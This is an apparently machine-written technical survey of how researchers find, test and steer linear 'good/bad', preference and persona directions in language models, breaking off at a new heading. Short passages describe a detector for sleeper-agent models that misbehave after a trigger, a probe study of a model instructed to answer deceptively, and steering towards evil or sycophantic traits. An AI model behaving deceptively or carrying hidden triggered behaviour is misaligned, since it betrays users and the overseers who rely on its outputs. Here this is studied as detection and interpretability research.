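# Linear evaluative directions in language models: reading behaviour and character from activations and embeddings

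## What a direction is and what makes it evaluative

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A vector with two entries is a point on a sheet of paper, and one with several thousand entries is a point in a space with much the same geometry. A direction in that space is a line with an arrow on it. If texts that express something good tend to sit further along a line than texts that express something bad, a researcher can score a new text by how far along the line it falls. Researchers have proposed such lines for sentiment, for truthfulness, for a model's own preferences, and for traits of the character the model speaks as, such as helpfulness or malice. The scores are easy to compute, but it is less clear what they measure, and most of the disagreement in the field is about this question.

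### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has one learned vector, and the table of these vectors is called the embedding matrix. The model looks up each token's starting vector in this table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. These vectors can have thousands of entries. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, a smaller one with 3,072 entries per vector and a larger one with 8,192.

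Context enters through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described a transformer as a stack of layers around a shared channel, the residual stream. At every token position, each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, attention, carries information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can pick up the fact that a river came earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. After ℓ layers the activation is a running sum:

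h_ℓ(x) = h₀(x) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ)

Here x is the text and h₀(x) is the starting vector from the embedding matrix. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a second table, the unembedding matrix, to get a probability for each possible next token.

The individual entries of these vectors need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 1,407th entry to stand for goodness or any other concept. A direction, which mixes all the entries in fixed proportions, survives the rotation. There may also be far more meaningful directions than entries, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *Understanding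 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on model internals, calls this the superposition hypothesis and treats it as plausible but unproven.

### Reading a number off a direction

The score for a property is the projection of an activation onto a direction. Suppose the activation is x = (3, 1) and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is how far x extends along w. The calculation is the same for activations with 8,192 entries. A linear probe adds a constant to this sum, so its score is w·x + b, where w and b are fitted to labelled examples.

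Kozlowski and Boutyline built 32 axes from pairs of opposites (good–bad, beautiful–ugly, soft–hard), projected the activations for 360 words onto each axis, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlation was above 0.8 on the best axes and only a little above 0.3 on the worst. Projection, a simple sum, thus captures a good part of what people mean by such words, but how much depends heavily on the scale.

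Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores length. For the two vectors above, it is 2.6 divided by the length of x (about 3.16), which gives 0.82. Parallel vectors score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. Two random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always score close to 0, so even a moderate cosine can indicate that two directions are related. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of that word also shifted on other axes, roughly in proportion to their cosine with the steered axis. In their example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" is likely to make the model call it soft as well.

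Projections and cosines depend on a rule for measuring angles, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not determine which rule is right. Stretching the unembedding vectors and applying the inverse change to the vectors they are multiplied with leaves every next-token probability the same but changes the cosines. Park and colleagues propose a rule under which concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, are perpendicular.

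Two more statistics describe how well a score separates two groups of texts. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three good texts score 5, 4 and 2 and two bad texts score 3 and 1, the good text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, so averages of 6 and 4 with a standard deviation of 2 give a d of 1. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks a model prefers and found that it also separated true statements from false ones, with a d of about 1.9 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, those values would correspond to AUROCs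 of roughly 0.91 and 0.82.

Such readings are attractive partly because they take very little computation. A projection in the larger Llama model takes 8,192 multiplications on numbers the model has already computed, whereas producing one token takes tens of billions. Building the direction can take much more work. The readings are also continuous, so a score can change slightly while the wording of the output stays the same.

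The other advantage of a projection is that it does not rely on what a model says about its own preferences or honesty. The evidence on such self-reports is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. They also cite one in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. They conclude that a model can have access to its own workings in favourable conditions, but that this access is unreliable in general. Still, a projection may not tell us more than the transcript would. The same survey reports a test in which tools for reading activations gave no advantage over the transcript alone for predicting how a model would behave under changed circumstances.

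### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that there is a line to find. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of that assumption: a model represents a concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept in a given text is how far the activation reaches along it. As a formula:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction for one concept, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present in the text x. If activations have this form, projecting h(x) onto φ should roughly recover α, and adding φ to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The idea goes back to older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen".

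The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples. For instance, models represent the days of the week as a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. The weak version, that only some concepts have directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept for which no direction was found is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim limited to one model, one location in it, one definition of the property and one dataset.

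A model trained on the board game Othello shows why it matters exactly which property a probe tests. Researchers first trained probes to tell black pieces from white ones. These reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes tested a slightly different property, whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Good" is much vaguer than "black". It could mean pleasant, morally right, useful to the user or wanted by the current character, and a probe for one of these may miss a direction for another.

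Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of "linear": that differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without disturbing others. They proved that the three senses are connected under certain conditions, but only for the vectors just before the model picks its next token. Most probing and steering happens in the middle layers, which the proof does not cover. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adds that a linear representation need not be one-dimensional, as long as features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector pointing the same way. A single score for "good" also assumes that "decent" and "superb" differ in how far they lie along one line, and that this line captures whatever the researcher means by good.

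### Descriptive, evaluative and persona-like properties

Most properties for which people have found directions are descriptive, such as whether a text is in French, whether a city lies in the north, or whether a passage is about ice cream. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. In their example, a model may represent ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative.

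A sentiment direction tracks the valence of a text, which is easy to confuse with the model's own preferences. For example, a direction that picks out reviews calling a film superb tracks how positive the reviewer's words are. A model has to represent this to predict the next sentence, regardless of whether it would choose the film itself.

Persona-like properties describe the speaker, rather than the subject being discussed or how favourably it is judged. A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt or further training can make it answer as another character, such as a villain. Persona-like and evaluative properties interact because what counts as favourable depends on who is speaking. For example, a villain would welcome the same request for help with blackmail that the assistant would rather not fulfil.

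To call a direction evaluative, Gilg and colleagues set three conditions:

- Its reading predicts what the model prefers, across tasks and contexts.
- Its reading for a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

Prediction alone would be weak evidence that a direction is evaluative. If a model usually picks mathematics over spam, a probe can predict its choices quite well just by recognising topics. Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed removes most of this shortcut. It doesn't remove all of it, because researchers usually change the preference by changing the prompt, and a probe could detect the new prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. Steering tests whether the direction plays a part in the choice or merely accompanies the preference.

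In Gilg and colleagues' experiments on choices between pairs of tasks, Gemma-3-27B met all three conditions. Qwen-3.5-122B met the first two, but steering it did not produce a comparable effect. They do not claim to have found a single preference direction, since several mutually perpendicular probes tracked the same preferences. Meeting the conditions also does not show that a model feels anything. According to Gilg and colleagues, some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and their experiments do not test for such experiences.

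### Decodable, used and general

A property is *decodable* if some linear function of the activations recovers it, and *used* if the model's later computation depends on it. A direction is *general* if it keeps working with new wordings, topics and settings. These are separate claims. If a linear probe separates good texts from bad ones almost perfectly, the difference is decodable, but the model may not use it and the direction may not be general.

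A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also learn features that happen to correlate with its target. Park and colleagues observe that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly learn to detect maleness.

A direction can be useful for detection even if the model itself does not rely on it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off hidden bad behaviour. The detector's direction came from simple contrasts, for example between answering yes and no to a question about doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Whether the model relies on that direction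 matters only if someone wants to use it to change the model.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can decode with what the model uses, taking a probe for truth that was known to work. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. They then broke the model's activations down into about 16,000 learned features, each with its own direction, and ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only 11–14%. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

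The difference is real but less dramatic than it looks from the 27%. In five repeat runs, removing the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 5.9%. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest, since nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the model doesn't use something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' vectors changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the objects' vectors, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

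Successful steering in one setting does not show that a direction works in others, so generality needs separate evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift from one layer or language to another. In an older example, GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly answered 75% of analogy questions of the king-and-queen kind correctly, but Lee and colleagues recount that its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test. Sometimes studies use the same name for different properties. Lee and colleagues point to "gender", which meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. A direction that handles the first may not help with the second.

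## How a direction is built, read and tested

Researchers build most of these directions in one of four ways. They average the vector differences between pairs of opposite words, subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, fit a regression to numerical scores, or find the direction along which many vectors vary most. Each method produces a vector with as many entries as an activation, so projection works the same way for all of them. But the methods need different data and can produce quite different vectors for the same property.

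### Averaging antonym pairs

The simplest recipe needs only a list of opposites. To build an axis from cruel to kind, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took ten antonym pairs, looked up each word in the embedding matrix and averaged the differences:

d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

Here aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the vectors for the two words in pair j, N is the number of pairs, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair the same weight, so a pair whose words lie far apart can't dominate. Averaging helps because "good" and "bad" also differ in how common they are and in their secondary meanings, while "great" and "awful" differ in other incidental ways. These incidental differences partly cancel, and whatever the pairs share remains, including anything unwanted. For example, if the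 positive words are mostly the more common ones, the direction will partly track how common a word is.

Kozlowski and colleagues scored each word by the cosine similarity between its vector and d. This method works only for words that are a single token, so they had to leave out 59 of the 360 words in their survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline later avoided this limit by using activations, which they collected by running each word through four prompts. They averaged the ten antonym differences as before.

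### Difference in means

Difference in means replaces the word pairs with two sets of texts, one with the property and one without:

v = (average of h(x) over the positive texts) − (average of h(x) over the negative texts)

The score for a new text is h(x)·v, usually after scaling v to length 1. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a reason to compute v by averaging the differences between paired positive and negative activations. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same shift v*, the average difference is exactly v*. A popular alternative uses the direction along which the differences vary most, but it gives no direction in this ideal case because the differences are identical. Real differences do vary, but the direction in which they vary most need not be the shift they share.

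Sometimes there is no obvious negative set. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround: subtract the average over the whole dataset from the average over the positive texts. If a fraction p of the dataset is positive, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between the averages of the positive texts and all the others, so it points the same way as that difference but is shorter. The researcher still has to choose the other texts.

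Persona vectors apply difference in means to a model's own responses. Chen and colleagues introduced the pipeline in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Later studies reuse it with small changes:

1. **Describe the trait.** For altruism, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, described responses that put other people's benefit first, often at some cost to the speaker.
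2. **Write opposed system prompts.** A typical set has five instructions that elicit the trait and five that elicit its opposite. A language model also writes questions on which the trait is likely to show.
3. **Sample responses.** Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, paired every instruction with 20 questions and sampled ten responses to each pair, which gave 1,000 responses on each side.
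4. **Filter them.** A judge model rates how strongly each response shows the trait, usually from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one less than 50. Other studies also discard incoherent responses.
5. **Average over tokens.** At the chosen layer, the activations for all the tokens in a response become one average vector.
6. **Subtract.** The persona vector is the average over the remaining positive responses minus the average over the remaining negative ones.

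Without the filter, a refusal to act evil would count as an example of evil. But the filter also makes the vector depend on how the judge scores the trait. If the judge scores rude responses as evil, the vector will partly represent rudeness. Averaging over the response does not entirely remove the instruction's influence. If the instruction is still in the context when researchers record the activations, attention can carry information about it into the response tokens.

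The pipeline also needs a model that can act out the character it is given. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied it to unfinished versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. These had not yet learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the story. The earliest versions could not write fluently enough to yield a vector, but they may still have had such a direction.

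### Ridge regression on scores

Some properties come as a scale rather than as two groups. For their preference probe, Gilg and colleagues needed a number for how much the model prefers each task. Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and recorded which one it chose to complete. They then gave each task i a score μᵢ, called its utility, and adjusted the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Ridge regression finds the weights w and constant b that best predict these scores from the activations xᵢ:

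minimise Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first part measures the prediction error and the second penalises long weight vectors. The penalty matters because Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, while Gemma-3-27B's activations have more than 5,000 entries, so without it infinitely many weight vectors would fit those scores perfectly. Gilg and colleagues used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and 1,000 more to test the result.

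The ridge penalty can also change the vector's direction. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and ordinary least squares gives them weights (1, 1). Ridge multiplies each weight by s/(s + α), where s is the sum of that coordinate's squared deviations from its mean. If α = 10 and s is 90 for the first coordinate and 10 for the second, the weights become (0.9, 0.5), which tilts the vector towards the coordinate that varies more. For this reason, *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of steering in a model of chemical structures, used ordinary regression for its steering directions and treated ridge as a tool for prediction.

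*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a LessWrong post about a similar probe, first rescales every entry of the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Applying such a probe to raw activations requires dividing each weight by that entry's original standard deviation.

A direction that predicts well may still steer badly. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) compared methods for finding a direction in the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat that distinguishes the more pleasant of two scenarios. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was the most accurate, at about 83%. A direction made from just the words "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78%. But in later layers, the logistic regression direction steered the model significantly worse than most of the others, probably because the classifier had learned correlations that do not affect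 the model's output.

### Principal components of many persona vectors

Principal component analysis does not start from a named property. It finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most, and the researcher then works out what they mean. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied it to vectors for hundreds of characters, each an average over responses in which a model played that character. Call these vectors r₁ to rₙ and their average r̄. The first component is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

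Σₖ ((rₖ − r̄)·u)²

The first component is the line along which the characters are most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the researcher decides which end to call positive.

With 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model, the first component ran roughly from fantastical characters to ones resembling the default assistant. Lu and colleagues nevertheless recommend computing the direction as a difference in means, which subtracts the average of the character vectors from the default assistant's average activation. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they studied, but the first component may not mean the same thing in another model. It also depends on the list of characters, and if most of them were saints and villains, it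 might well track morality instead.

### Choices the formulas leave open

The formulas do not settle which layer to use, which tokens to read, which examples to keep or how to rescale the numbers. Four studies chose as follows:

| Recipe | Layer | Tokens | Examples kept | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym pairs (Kozlowski and colleagues) | None, since they used the embedding matrix | One per word | Ten pairs of single-token words | Each difference scaled to length 1 |
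| Difference in means (Sun and Zhang) | 20 of 28 | Average over the response | Pairs on the right sides of the judge's cut-off | None in the basic formula |
| Ridge regression (Gilg and colleagues) | 32 for the best readings, 23 for the strongest steering | End-of-turn marker | 4,000 tasks from five datasets | Penalty α chosen on separate tasks |
| Principal components (Lu and colleagues) | Middle layer | Average over the response | Characters with at least ten in-character responses | Average character vector subtracted |

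Some researchers choose the layer by testing. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions for states such as sad versus happy, then used the layer that best separated 40 other texts written to express one state or the other. The best layer for reading may differ from the best layer for steering, as the ridge example shows.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed token position often captured an end marker or padding, the filler that makes inputs equally long. The fix was to find, for each model, the closing parenthesis of its multiple-choice answer. Pooling activations over a whole response avoids this problem but obscures any change that happens partway through.

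Normalisation changes how much each difference counts. Martorell and Bianchi divided each entry of the mean difference by its variance within the two groups, which gives noisy entries less weight. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%.

### A worked example of a style confound

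Suppose activations have only two coordinates, evaluation and formality. A researcher collects positive texts whose activations average (2, 1) and negative texts whose activations average (0, −1). The positive texts are more formal, perhaps because they come from published reviews while the negative ones come from chat messages. The difference in means is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1.

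Now take a formal complaint at (−1, 2) and a casual rave at (1, −2). Their scores are:

- Formal complaint: −1 × 0.71 + 2 × 0.71 = +0.71
- Casual rave: 1 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71

Both scores have the wrong sign. Moving the cut-off wouldn't help, because the complaint scores higher than the rave. The researcher might never notice, since the original positive texts average +2.12 on this direction and the negative ones −0.71. New texts from the same two sources would probably score as expected too.

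If the researcher balances formality, so that the two sets average (2, 0) and (0, 0), the direction becomes (1, 0). The complaint then scores −1 and the rave +1, both correct. Subtracting the formality part, (2, 2) − (0, 2) = (2, 0), would also work, but only if the researcher already knows which direction represents formality. Collecting more texts from the unbalanced sources would not help, and neither would dividing by the variance if texts within each set vary equally in evaluation and formality.

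The same thing happens in real models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested ten concepts with about 90% of the examples drawn from one topic. A vector built from averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, compared with 0.71 for formality in the example above, and its steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction restored the score. In an image-generation study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction built from prompts about young women and old men also changes the gender of the person in the picture.

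*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because the failures were concentrated on one answer, the vectors mostly captured a preference for the other answer. A vector built from principal components had the same fault, so changing the method may not fix the problem. The paper lists balancing the answers across successes and failures as one remedy.

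### Steering and its controls

The basic steering formula adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + βv

In Sun and Zhang's altruism experiment, Qwen 2.5-7B had $100 to share with another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering strength of β = 3. Stronger steering made its responses less coherent, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

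A β of 3 in one study can't be compared with a β of 3 in another, because the effect depends on the length of v and on the size of the model's activations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers nevertheless usually report raw coefficients. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid the problem by writing

h ← h + c·m·v/‖v‖

where m is the average length of the activations at that layer. A c of 0.05 then means a push of 5% of the usual length, in any model.

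Steering a model hard enough in any direction will change its behaviour, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the direction is the right one. The standard control is to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. Gilg and colleagues found that a random direction had no effect on which task Gemma chose. Martorell and Bianchi got a more mixed result when they steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions while the models rated their own states. Only four of their probes' eight effects were larger than the effects of all 20 random directions.

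Random directions are a fairly weak control, because most of them may have little effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One is a vector built from the same examples with the labels shuffled. The other is a vector scaled until it disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors, built by difference in means, moved behaviour by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while all three controls stayed near zero. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also requires an opposing direction to reverse the effect. For example, if a Paris vector makes "Paris" more likely than "Tokyo", a Tokyo vector should do the opposite.

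A direction's readings need to be compared with those of random directions. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, random directions identified the more pleasant scenario about 60% of the time. This is above 50% partly because every direction, including the random ones, was first flipped to point towards the pleasant side.

The same comparison also tested the effect of removing each direction. For a direction v of length 1, replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the component of h along v, and a newly trained classifier then measures how much information about the property remains. Little remained after removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing the "Love" minus "Hate" direction or the logistic regression direction had no noticeable effect, although both had classified well. A direction can therefore give good readings even when most of the information about the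 property lies along other directions.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of these methods. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, it used 72 positive responses, which another language model wrote to include the concept, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model. Some detection tests were deliberately hard because the text contained a word associated with the concept but used it in another sense.

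To score steering, a judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
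| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many separate features.

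Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. However, it only slightly outperformed a classifier that only counts words, so vocabulary alone was enough for most of these detections. For steering, difference in means scored barely a quarter as high as asking the model to include the concept. The linear probe steered less than half as well as difference in means, although the two were tied on detection.

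In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) found that sparse autoencoders had done badly in earlier steering tests partly because their features were poorly labelled. With better labels, steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still fell short of prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method did outscore prompting. They noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained vectors at every layer to imitate the prompt's effect, with a strength that varied by token. At the layer-20 settings, their method scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller Gemma model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the responses became noticeably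 less relevant to the question.

Plain difference in means still did badly in their tests of persona traits. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared the methods at the same coherence as prompting. Average trait scores out of 100 were 29 to 35 for difference in means, 72 to 96 for prompting, and 84 to 96 for the trained method.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a fixed vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903 on AxBench, while difference in means scored 0.322. The weakness of difference in means therefore does not come from adding one fixed vector at one layer. When it fails to steer a model, another direction at the same layer may work much better.

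## Good and bad as directions among word vectors

Psychologists measured goodness as a position on a line decades before anyone looked for it inside a language model. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard or beautiful–ugly. They collected ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales, then used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, to find a few underlying scores that would roughly reproduce all the ratings.

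Three scores were enough to reproduce most of the variation. Osgood called them evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The rating of word i on scale j is then roughly

ratingᵢⱼ ≈ aⱼEᵢ + bⱼPᵢ + cⱼAᵢ

Here E, P and A are the word's three scores, and a, b and c are their weights on that scale. Two scales with similar weights produce similar ratings, even if their adjectives have different dictionary meanings. Evaluation accounted for the most variation, and the same three factors appeared in dozens of cultures. Later researchers reported further factors, such as how typical or complex a thing is, so the three are a useful but incomplete summary.

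The survey of 1,750 Americans behind both Kozlowski studies updates a semantic differential survey from 1958. It uses the same 360 words and 20 of the same scales, and adds 16 mostly social ones, such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues found Osgood's pattern again in the ratings of 301 of these words. The component that explained the most variation ran from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". Another ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and another from "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies".

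If these associations shape how people write, word vectors learned from text should contain them. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared publicly available word vectors with surveys of people's beliefs about different kinds of people, on 17 dimensions of social meaning. The two matched closely on average, but much better on some dimensions, such as gender, than on others, such as race.

### The moral direction in sentence embeddings

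Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to find right and wrong inside a transformer in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They studied a version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, that had been further trained to represent a whole sentence as a single vector, called a sentence embedding.

They chose 64 verbs, from "murder" and "torture" through "go" and "talk" to "hug" and "congratulate". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the ten embeddings. The first principal component of the 64 averages was their "moral direction". Only the verb changes between the sets of questions, so they expected the averages to differ most in how acceptable the action is. They scaled the scores so that "kill people" scored −1.

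This component explained 25.64% of the variance. To test it, Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no moral questions to 29 people at a German university and to 234 people in ten countries. Scores on it correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. The next two components did not correlate with the answers.

The scores also depended partly on context. Killing time scored 0.4, although killing people scored −1. In a set of 966 pairs of similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the more acceptable statement had the higher score 84% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the candidate next words of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. Some scores differed sharply from people's answers. Eating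 meat scored −0.6, while the international group's answers averaged +0.8. Helping old people scored 0.1, compared with 0.9 from the same group.

Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the direction it finds still depends on which verbs the researcher chooses. When Schramowski and colleagues drew 64 verbs at random from the 1,000 most common in English, the correlation with people's answers was 0.64 for one draw, 0.60 for another and −0.01 for a third. The third draw included "kill", so one strongly negative verb was not enough. But a new set of clearly good and bad verbs, with none of the original ones, gave a component that correlated at 0.92 with the original. The method therefore finds a stable direction if the researcher supplies verbs that differ mainly in how good or bad they are.

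"Moral" may also be too narrow a label for this direction. The positive verbs included "relax", "cuddle" and "enjoy", which are pleasant but not especially virtuous. A direction built from them could simply be Osgood's evaluation dimension. The correlation with people's answers can't rule this out, because people mostly approve of doing pleasant things and disapprove of doing harmful ones.

### The same method in five languages

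In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Arabic, Czech, English, German and Mandarin Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions, then compared the scores with the answers from the earlier study.

The results depended on how Hämmerl and colleagues turned a sentence into one vector. When they averaged the token vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual model, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.10. Most other models also did poorly, although a few combinations of model and language reached 0.6 or 0.7. They then trained XLM-R further on pairs of sentences, so that each sentence's embedding would lie closer to its partner's than to those of other sentences. After this training, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.86 in all five languages. The sentence pairs had no moral labels, but the training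 changed the embeddings, so the good results apply to the retrained model and not to the original XLM-R.

The scores in the five languages also correlated with one another, at 0.78 to 0.95. In another version of XLM-R, trained to give translations of a sentence similar embeddings, these correlations were 0.96 to 0.98, higher than any model's correlation with the human answers. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that training on translations had made the scores artificially similar across languages.

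To see what the scores responded to, they compared film subtitles in English with their German and Czech translations. For each comparison, they read the 500 sentence pairs whose scores differed most. Many of the errors came from single words:

- The German phrase "Pures Gift" means "pure poison", but XLM-R gave it a score of +0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift". A model trained only on German gave it −0.61.
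- "Traitors like you!" had a positive score in English, probably because of the words "like you". Its German translation had a negative one.
- "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") scored +0.90 in XLM-R, for no obvious reason.

These are the worst cases out of a large collection, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

Negation also caused problems when Hämmerl and colleagues scored the statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of which moral concerns matter to people. They had to remove words such as "not" and "never", and reword statements that condemned something bad, because mentioning the bad thing lowered the score. Even then, the scores did not match the average answers from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. The statement "It is better to do good than to do bad" scored anywhere from −0.55 to slightly above zero, depending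 on the model and language. Differences in these scores between languages are therefore poor evidence of differences between cultures.

### Many scales at once

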